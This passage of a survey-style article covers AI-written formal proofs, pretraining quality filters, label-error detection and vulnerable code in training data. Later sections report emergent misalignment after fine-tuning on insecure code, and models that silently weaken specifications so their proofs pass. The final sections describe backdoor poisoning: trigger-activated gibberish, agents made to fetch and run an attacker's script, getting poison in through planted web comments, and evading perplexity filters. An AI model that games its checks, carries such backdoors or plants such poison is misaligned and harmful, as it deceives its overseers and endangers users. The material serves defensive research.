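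*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small kernel of 6,657 lines, down to the bytes of the compiled program. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or roughly 240 lines per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. Its length hardly matters to reviewers, because nobody has to read it, but somebody has to pay for the tokens, the units of text the model generates. *Pre-QED* (2026) lists a lower token cost among the changes needed before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

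### What the checker takes for granted

The shop's injectable order page leaks everyone's orders without crashing, so it could meet a no-crash specification and still be badly vulnerable. A decompression library that always returned the wrong file could also meet one. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a decompression library, conforms to the published standard for the format, which is a stronger property than not crashing. That proof was possible because somebody had already written a precise standard.

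Using a fuzz harness as the specification narrows the result further. As *Pre-QED* points out, the proof covers only the calls that the harness makes, whereas an application may call the same functions in a different order or with other settings. *Pre-QED* expresses doubt that fuzz harnesses suit verification at all. Their one great advantage is that they already exist for many important libraries.

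The machine model can also differ from the real machine. The proofs use RISC-V, but Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Most people also use glibc, a more complicated standard library than the one in the proofs. Leip gives the example of `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text, which takes 14 instructions in the simpler library on RISC-V but 316 in the version that glibc selected for the x86 processor in Leip's project. A RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the C source code that both versions share, but it provides no evidence about code written specially for x86.

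Leip's team has since proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the program runs on one specific processor and that its requests to the Linux kernel for memory always succeed. Such assumptions are reasonable, but users need to know about them. For instance, a proof that uses a machine model without time can't rule out the fault described earlier in Django's password check, where response times could reveal which usernames exist.

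Sometimes the machine model is wrong. While verifying xv6, the researchers found a bug in the formal description of RISC-V they relied on. Ordinary testing can catch some of these errors. *Keel* (2026) describes a formally verified proof checker for the Linux kernel. Its developers fed about 64 million altered proofs to the compiled program to test whether a real compiler and real memory behaved as their proof assumed. The program never crashed, while the same kind of fuzzing exposed several bugs in an earlier checker.

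In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the property and the program instead. This would avoid much confusion. A buyer could take "verified libexpat" to mean that the library has no faults, whereas "verified that this test of libexpat doesn't crash on inputs under 64 MB" states what was proved.

Most policies about who may see which data have no specification that code could be proved to meet, and the faults that models avoid least often when they write code come from these unstated policies. An online shop could specify that every order a page returns must belong to the customer who is logged in. A prover could check code against that rule, but somebody must first decide what support staff may see and what happens when two people share an account.

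Where people have agreed on exactly what code should do, proofs can show much more than that it won't crash. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents proved that its unmodified code for ARM processors provides authentication and forward secrecy. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Cryptographers have spent decades defining these properties precisely, while few web shops have similarly precise specifications for their code.

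### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Kleppmann hopes developers will stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read a compiler's machine code. They would state what the program should do, and the model would supply the code and a proof. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), built with Microsoft Research, is a prototype of this. A team reviews and approves the intended behaviour, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, then checks the agent's proof. Tests cover whatever can't be proved. GitHub Next's diagram shows much less time spent on review, but GitHub Next describes the widths as illustrative in the caption, so the diagram isn't evidence that the approach saves time.

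Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reply that the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the description of the program. If a language model writes both of these as well as the proof, and nobody reviews them, the checker may certify a statement that is true but of no interest. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move, but expects writing a specification to be far easier than writing a proof. They therefore disagree mostly about how much difficulty remains and how much of it models can take over.

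One of Tolmach and Klaus's examples shows how a specification can be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers gave a model a deliberately false algebraic claim, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", to translate into Lean. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) = 9 × 3^x. The model's translation declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and the checker would be right to accept the proof.

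The 2026 measurements vary a lot with the task:

| Task | Looks right | Holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Stating graduate-level mathematics in Lean | 89.5% compile | 60.5% are faithful |
| Describing existing distributed systems | Nearly 100% correct syntax | About 46% conformance to the code |
| Specifying the problems in CLEVER, a verification benchmark | 98.8% arguably valid | 81.3% also pass the benchmark's scoring |

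The first two rows come from studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite, and the third from ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research. CLEVER's problems are short and come with a description of what the program should do, which probably explains much of the better result. Describing an existing system is harder because the model has to work out what the code does. When asked to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of etcd's algorithm from a published paper. The description passed every check even though it had little to do with etcd itself. Proofs about compiled programs avoid this error because they start from the actual instructions.

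Having a second model review the specifications helps only partly. In one study of Verus specifications, LLM judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the problem. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean and prove something about each. At first the agents did as asked, but a later review rejected more than half of the functions it examined because the proofs, though valid, established almost nothing. One type of theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes.

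Andrews and Zhang's reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also pass each proof. The specification for `get_order` above would fail this check, because a function that always returns −1 would satisfy it by never reading outside the list. That is acceptable if the aim is only to rule out memory errors, but not if the proof is meant to show that customers can see their orders. As with model-written security tests, a team can also plant a fault in the code and check that the proof fails.

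They also run each accepted statement against real Python, which exposed several valid proofs whose conclusions were false of the real program. In one case, requests for memory always succeeded in the Lean copy. By November, 4,071 functions had passed review, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory, and a reproducible crash is useful even if the theorem that led to it was poor.

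*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* says that models also sometimes silently change a specification to make it easier to prove. The remedy is to settle the specification before the proof begins. Chaudhuri and colleagues had people guide the agent that wrote the specifications for Signal, and accepted a proof only if it matched the approved text. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by contrast, a mistake in the definitions weakened a theorem, and Claude proved the stronger version anyway. Because this is only one company's experience, it does not justify skipping the safeguard.

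The Signal project's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model, which people still have to review. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and few people can read it. The machine model can be reused, so the next project for the same processor should need less new review.

Proofs save the most human effort when one specification fits many programs. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues for writing a generator of specifications once and applying it to any number of tasks, so that human oversight doesn't grow with the amount of code. The no-crash specification, for example, has the same form for all 239 harnesses. Proofs will therefore probably replace human review for memory errors well before they replace human review of access rules, which someone has to write separately for each application.

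## Removing low-quality and mislabelled training data

Developers can test whether a kind of web page is good training data by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. This is the nearest equivalent to using a proof checker to determine whether a proof about a program is valid. Each comparison takes a lot of compute, so developers score individual documents with a classifier that needs little compute, and use a limited number of training runs to test how well the classifier works.

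### How a quality filter works

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a procedure that many later filters follow. They started from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of text from the public web. Fixed rules had already taken out adult sites, pages in other languages, many duplicates and obvious junk. The quality filter then had four steps:

1. A large model grades a sample. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.
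2. A small classifier learns to predict the grades. It turns a page into a list of numbers that represents the content, then combines those numbers into a score. The team trained it on 410,000 of the graded pages and tested it on the other 50,000.
3. The classifier scores the whole collection. This took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Llama has more than 600 times as many parameters as the classifier, so having it grade every page would have cost far too much.
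4. A threshold decides what stays. The team kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

The resulting dataset is FineWeb-Edu. To test it, the team trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, changing only the data. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU because its questions have four options, so the margin over guessing grew by half, from 8 percentage points to 12.

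The classifier had an F1 score of 82% for identifying good pages in the held-out set, where F1 combines precision and recall. Llama's grades served as the correct answers, so the score measures how closely the classifier matches Llama, not whether Llama's grades are right.

The other influential filter of that year, from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), relied on examples of good text instead of grades. The team trained fastText, a very simple classifier, to distinguish about 200,000 of these examples from the same number of random web pages. The good examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The team then kept the 10% of documents that looked most like the good examples.

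This simple method beat the more sophisticated ones the team tried. On a score averaged over 22 tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, a model trained without the filter scored 27.5 and one trained with it scored 30.2. Asking a language model directly whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. Choosing pages by how many other pages link to them gave 26.1, worse than no filter. The team later trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its filtered web text plus some code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained with 6.6 times as much computing.

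### Choosing the threshold

Developers usually set a threshold by building several versions of the dataset, training a small model on each and comparing benchmark scores. Small differences in scores can be due to chance, so Penedo and colleagues trained two models on different random samples of each version and averaged the results. They also chose benchmarks whose scores varied little between samples. In total, they trained more than 70 models, which took about 80,000 chip-hours.

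Li and colleagues varied both the threshold and the good examples, using models of 7 billion parameters:

| Good examples | Share of documents kept | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and popular web links | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
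| Wikipedia alone | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |

The choice of good examples mattered more than the threshold, and the best threshold depended on the benchmark. On a wider set of 53 tasks, keeping 15% did marginally better than keeping 10%. Penedo and colleagues similarly chose a threshold score of 3 because stricter filtering improved results on exam questions but worsened them on some other tests. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

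Researchers disagree about whether small models can reliably show which data is best for training a large one. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, training a model takes 26 chip-hours at the smallest scale and 3,700 at 7 billion parameters. They compared ten ways of selecting data and found that scores at the two scales had a correlation of 0.84, which rose to 0.98 when the smaller model had 3 billion parameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that such tests use the same training settings for every dataset, whereas a developer would tune the settings to the chosen data before the real run. When they changed the learning rate slightly, the ranking of two versions of the DataComp-LM data reversed.

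The learning rate, η, sets how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers. After one step, the fall in the model's prediction error is roughly

fall in error = *a*η − *b*η²,

where *a* measures how well the step's direction suits the test text and *b* measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 10 and *b* = 30, while dataset B has *a* = 9 and *b* = 20. With η = 0.01, the error falls by 0.097 on A and 0.088 on B, so A looks better. With η = 0.2, it falls by 0.8 on A and 1.0 on B, and the order reverses.

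Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, so that the second term hardly matters. In tests on 23 datasets, the ranking from a model with 125 million parameters had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned model eight times its size. The low learning rate leaves the small models badly undertrained, but they are used only to rank datasets. The method has not yet been tested on a model of frontier size, since the largest in these experiments had 1 billion parameters.

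Small runs also favour strict thresholds because they use so little text that they never run out, and a lower learning rate doesn't fix this. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a dataset from Nvidia, estimates that after thorough removal of near-duplicates, FineWeb-Edu contains only 0.2 trillion tokens of distinct text and the DataComp-LM dataset 1.0 trillion. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would go through the first 75 times and the second 15 times. Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) treats four to eight passes as the reasonable limit. Languages with less text on the web reach the limit much sooner. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the best 10% of Arabic pages meant repeating them ten times to fill even a test run of 103 billion tokens.

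One inexpensive way to check a filter is to train a model on the text it rejected. For the German filter in *From Data to Device* (2026), that model did worst of all, as it should if the filter works. Penedo and colleagues got the opposite result from an early attempt to remove duplicates. In a web snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text they kept produced a worse model than the 90% they removed. When they read the text, they found more advertisements and keyword lists in the part they had kept, and they changed the method.

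### What the classifier selects

It is natural to assume that a filter like DataComp-LM's finds text that resembles its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document the score

score = *p*(good) / (*p*(good) + *p*(web)),

where *p*(good) is how likely the document is to occur among the good examples and *p*(web) how likely it is to occur in the unfiltered web text. Suppose one document has likelihoods of 8 and 2 (in some tiny unit) and another has 10 and 10. The second is more typical of the good examples, yet it scores 0.5 and the first scores 0.8. The classifier prefers text that is unlike the ordinary web.

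This explains why, as the researchers made the filter stricter, their models usually improved on benchmarks but eventually got worse at predicting the good examples. Models trained on the filtered web text could even beat models trained on the good examples themselves, because those examples contain some poor text too. Li and colleagues had similarly found that adding Wikipedia, books and other respected sources improved models trained on poorly filtered web text, but lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text came from their own filter. A developer with a good filter may therefore gain little from adding such sources.

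Style alone can make a page differ from ordinary web text, so that difference is an imperfect sign of quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the rewritten pages an average score of 1.49, up from 1.19 for the originals. An attacker could exploit this preference. The researchers also had people grade 100 pages using the instructions that Llama had followed. The human grades were 0.77 points lower on average, so the classifier's high scores probably came partly from learning from Llama's grades. That gap may be larger than usual, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

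Filters can also fail on text unlike anything in their training sample. Nvidia translated web pages from nine languages into English and scored them with its existing classifiers. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the team found only after training began that some advertisements and everyday conversations were scoring highly.

Filtering for textbook-like text makes models worse in ways that exam questions don't measure. FineWeb-Edu contains relatively more text about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it are better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and programming text, and worse at predicting Reddit and the web in general. Part of the gain on MMLU surely arises because the filter and the benchmark both favour school knowledge.

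Filtering also affects whose writing stays in the training data. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on high-school newspapers. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the filter favoured newspapers from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Their detector found it in 0.03% of FineWeb documents but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove it than mainstream English.

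However, the detector was unreliable. When speakers of the variety read a sample of texts it had selected from another dataset, they found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove. These figures could therefore overstate the bias, though a filter that selects for formal prose would probably still have some.

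### Filters since 2024

Newer filters mostly try to avoid discarding good text along with the bad. Nvidia combined several classifiers that judge quality by different criteria, so that a document could qualify in more than one way. The full dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of distinct web text. According to *Nemotron-H*, models trained on it perform about as well as models trained on DataComp-LM's dataset, which has a quarter as much distinct text. Models trained on the highest-quality part of Nvidia's dataset score 5.6 points higher on MMLU than those trained on DataComp-LM's.

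*CuraWeb* (2026) replaces the single score with nine, each from 0 to 3, and takes redundancy and diversity into account. Because practical helpfulness has its own score, a plainly written repair guide could be kept even if it has little educational value. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) filters individual lines, so a developer can cut a cookie notice out of a good article. *From Data to Device* uses a model to rewrite documents that fall just short of the threshold. This keeps more text, but the model may introduce errors.

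Some developers let the model in training influence the choice of data. *MiniCPM4* (2025) picks its classifier's examples of good text on the principle that text which improves a language model should also be good for training a filter. *DAiSy* (2026) has no fixed threshold and selects data during training by how much the data seem to help on a small target set. With 721 highly rated FineWeb-Edu pages as the target, benchmark scores improved, although the target contained no benchmark questions. Selecting data only for similarity to the target made the model much worse at general web text, which fits Nait Saada and colleagues' finding that similarity is the wrong goal.

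### Finding wrong labels

Quality filters suit pretraining text, which is unlabelled. They can't find label errors in fine-tuning or test sets, because a well-written example may still have the wrong label.

*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a widely used way to find such mistakes. A developer trains a classifier on part of the labelled data and has it predict the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. The method then sets a threshold for each class *j*, which is the mean predicted probability of *j* among the examples that carry the label *j*:

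*t*ⱼ = (1 / *n*ⱼ) × Σ *p*(*j* | *x*), summed over the *n*ⱼ examples *x* labelled *j*.

An example is suspect if the probability of some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes do, the method takes the most probable one. Here are eight functions with invented probabilities:

| Function | Label | *p*(safe) | *p*(vulnerable) | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
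| B | Safe | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |
| C | Safe | 0.85 | 0.15 | No |
| D | Safe | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| E | Vulnerable | 0.20 | 0.80 | No |
| F | Vulnerable | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| G | Vulnerable | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| H | Vulnerable | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes |

The threshold for "safe" is the mean of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.75. The threshold for "vulnerable" is the mean of 0.80, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.05, which is 0.50. D is suspect because its probability of being vulnerable, 0.70, exceeds 0.50. H is suspect because its probability of being safe, 0.95, exceeds 0.75.

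G shows why each class has its own threshold. The classifier gives G a 0.60 probability of being safe, so a rule that flagged every disagreement with the label would flag it. But this classifier tends to assign high probabilities to "safe", and 0.60 is low by comparison. The method corrects for this tendency, so it can work even when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

A suspect label may still be right. D could be the injectable query that somebody marked as safe by mistake. H could be a function that shows a customer's orders without checking who is asking. Its code looks sound because the fault is a missing line, so the classifier misjudges it even though the label is correct. Deleting every suspect example would remove H, which has the kind of vulnerability that the detector most needs to learn. For code, attacking the running function can show whether the label is right.

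In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this method on the test sets of well-known benchmarks and had people check the labels it flagged. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks*. A wrong label in a test set is especially harmful because it penalizes models that give the correct answer.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) manually rechecked 375 examples from two datasets that test whether a model can translate English sentences into formal logic, and found errors in about 42% of them. Correcting the labels raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 points, without any change to the models themselves.

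### Language models as label checkers

Checking every label by hand is slow, so the same team also had a language model pick out the examples most likely to be wrong for people to check. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from American court decisions, was checked in a similar way. GPT flagged a sentence if it chose a different label from the human one or had high enough confidence in another label, and a person then reread the sentence in context. This reduced the number of mislabelled sentences by nearly a fifth, which is useful but leaves most of the errors.

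The best evidence on precision comes from *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which studies mathematical statements that models had translated into a formal language. Its system asks a language model whether each translation kept the meaning, and also runs mechanical checks, such as putting numbers into the statement to see whether it comes out true. In one dataset, the system flagged 12 statements that had been labelled correct, and experts confirmed defects in eight, a precision of 67%. The four false alarms came from mistakes in connecting the checker to that project's data. Twelve flags are too few for a firm estimate, but the numerical checks found many defects that the language model had missed. However, these checks only work when a computer can test the answer, which isn't possible for most labels.

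As with vulnerability scanners, a label checker's precision falls when errors are rare. A checker with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 93% on a dataset where 42% of labels are wrong, but only 15% where 1% are wrong. Good results on a dataset with many wrong labels are therefore a poor reason to let a model overwrite labels in a dataset with few.

Some examples have no single right label. The readers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a text contained features of African American Language, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same readers scored −0.02, no better than chance, on whether a text reinforced stereotypes. The system in *Beyond LLM Judge* accepted three mathematical statements that another dataset had marked as incorrect, and experts found that in every case either the original problem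 was ambiguous or the label was wrong.

Confident learning can't distinguish between wrong labels, hard examples and disputed ones, because all three produce a confident prediction that differs from the given label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared confident learning's results with people's judgements on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that the two often picked out different images.

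Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, look for errors in subjective labels, such as the emotion in a message. They show a language model several labelled examples, including the one under test, and then ask it to label that one again. The model could copy the label it was shown, so a different answer suggests that the original label is hard to defend. In that case, their system replaces it with the model's label. People who rated the results found the method useful, but replacing labels automatically risks losing a range of human opinions in favour of the model's. Where annotators have good reason to differ, it is safer to keep all their answers and use the model only to find careless ones.

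### Vulnerable code in the training set

A quality filter does little to keep vulnerable code out. An old tutorial that teaches a query open to injection may still score highly for being clear, well organised and educational. Filters designed for code also mostly measure things other than security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes one that scores readability and modularity and another that applies more than 130 language-specific rules. One team kept only projects with many GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, but this made the data less diverse and the model worse.

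Some vulnerable code is easy to identify because a later version fixes it. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. Even in the cleaner version of the dataset, 19,944 files had a newer release that fixed a known CVE. Model developers can replace these files with the repaired ones, which loses no data and gives the model a secure example.

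Static analysis is the obvious tool for other code. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran the analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from public projects, and it flagged 6%. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) used a different analyser and removed a similar share of 4.4 million functions, though that share includes code with syntax errors and other defects unrelated to security.

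Xia and Alalfi then fine-tuned one small model on all their functions and another on only those that Bandit had passed, and gave both models the same five requests. One request was for code to check whether a user exists in a database. The model trained on everything pasted the username into the SQL command. The other used placeholders, as hoped, but its command repeated the same condition many times and never supplied a username, so it couldn't have worked. Most of the other answers were too broken to judge. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak, and it is too weak to show whether filtering helps a modern model.

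The benefit may also be modest. Static analysis usually overlooks missing permission checks, so they would remain in the filtered data. In the SecureVibe experiments, fine-tuning only on secure solutions didn't reliably make a model's code more secure. A convincing test would be to train two capable models, one on filtered code and one on unfiltered code, then attack the programs they write. Checking those programs with the analyser used for filtering would show only whether the model had learned to avoid that analyser's warnings.

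### Misbehaviour learned from insecure code

Training a model on insecure code can also change its behaviour outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

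Secure code did not have this effect, and apparently the same vulnerable code didn't either when the requests said it was for a security course. So the code itself can't be the whole cause. A common interpretation is that a model that learns to slip faults into people's programs also learns to act like the kind of character who would do so.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an intervention. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data and present in the model before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had had no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the effect comes from the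 model forgetting its earlier safety training, which is compatible with the first explanation. The paper also notes that later studies often use other bad data, such as risky financial advice, because models trained on insecure code tend to give incoherent answers.

For someone who filters data, the most important question is whether a small amount of bad code does any harm among plenty of good examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard test questions, GPT-4o misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. The problem seemed to have gone. Then they asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the conversation look more like the insecure examples:

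| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misbehaviour remained when only 5% of the training mixture was insecure code. Models that were afterwards trained on up to 10,000 good conversations also passed the standard test but failed the altered one. The security-course examples were less harmless than the first study had suggested, since GPT-4.1 misbehaved after training on them if a request mentioned an educational purpose.

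These measures reduced the misbehaviour, but the experiments are artificial. In every insecure example, the assistant betrays a user who asked for ordinary help, whereas most vulnerable code on the web comes from programmers' mistakes and makes up only a small part of a model's training data. The experiments don't show that accidental vulnerabilities in pretraining data make a model malicious. The results matter most for fine-tuning sets, which are small and present each answer as the way the model should behave. A developer should run security tests on the code in such a set before training, then test the trained model with both general questions and prompts that resemble the training data.

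Counting bad examples separately in each dataset may also understate the risk. In the experiments on the shared internal pattern, spreading a fixed number of bad examples across more subjects increased the misbehaviour.

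## Detecting deliberately poisoned training data

An attacker who chooses examples to escape a filter may need very few of them.

### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents a simple backdoor requires. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

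The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

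Gibberish is an easy and fairly harmless behaviour to plant. The poisoned documents were conspicuous, and the experiment had no filter to remove them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to poison a model with far more than 13 billion parameters.

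The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments posted under other people's web pages would get in. They simulated the posting on saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most pretraining text. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed ordinary quality and language filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which is feasible with automated commenting. The filters removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed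 only slightly more often (7.2%).

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned data was designed to make the models download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever they saw a file path containing a particular company's name. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the figure was 10.5%.

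These high rates took far more than 250 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens took roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but this result comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%. So 250 is a reasonable figure for a simple backdoor in a pretrained model, but nobody has shown that so few documents can make a finished agent run an attacker's command.

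The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million or more. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a fixed command, which could explain the difference. Neither study included a model close to frontier size.

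### Rare words and improbable text

The simplest detectors look for strange wording. One method compares how often each word occurs in the new data and in a trusted dataset, then flags examples containing words that are suspiciously common in the new data. It assumes that the trigger is a distinctive word and that the defender has a trusted dataset of the same kind.

Another method uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

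perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)).

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose an attacker replaces one token with a trigger that has a probability of one in a million. In a text of 20 tokens, the perplexity rises to about 34, which a filter might notice. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it rises to 20.2, which is well within normal variation. A perplexity filter can therefore easily miss a single odd word in a long page, but it would very probably catch the gibberish documents in the 250-document study, because hundreds of their tokens are random.

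A perplexity filter may miss a trigger that reads naturally. In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) poisoned Hindi text classifiers using either uncommon words or an everyday sentence meaning "I bought last week" as the trigger. The sentence worked better, with a success rate of up to 98.9%, against 68.4% for the uncommon words. A filter that combined perplexity scores from several language models lowered average success by 46.4% for the words and 44.1% for the sentence, which is useful but still leaves a working attack.

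In another experiment, the poisoned examples were *more* predictable than the clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on three poisoned datasets, with the threshold set to remove fewer than 5% of clean examples. The filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. In a dataset of tweets, the median perplexity was 233 for clean text and 59 for poisoned text. Flagging the most predictable text instead would have worked quite well on two of the three datasets. But a defender rarely knows in advance which way the poison will differ, and an attacker who can measure perplexity can adjust the poisoned text until its perplexity matches that of clean text.

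Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software change, stating that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. This worked much better than sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command (92.7% against 3.2%). The prose also has fewer features that a filter could detect, because it has no chat formatting and the path contains no unusual string.

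Having a language model rewrite web pages can destroy poison that depends on exact wording. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

### Outliers inside a model

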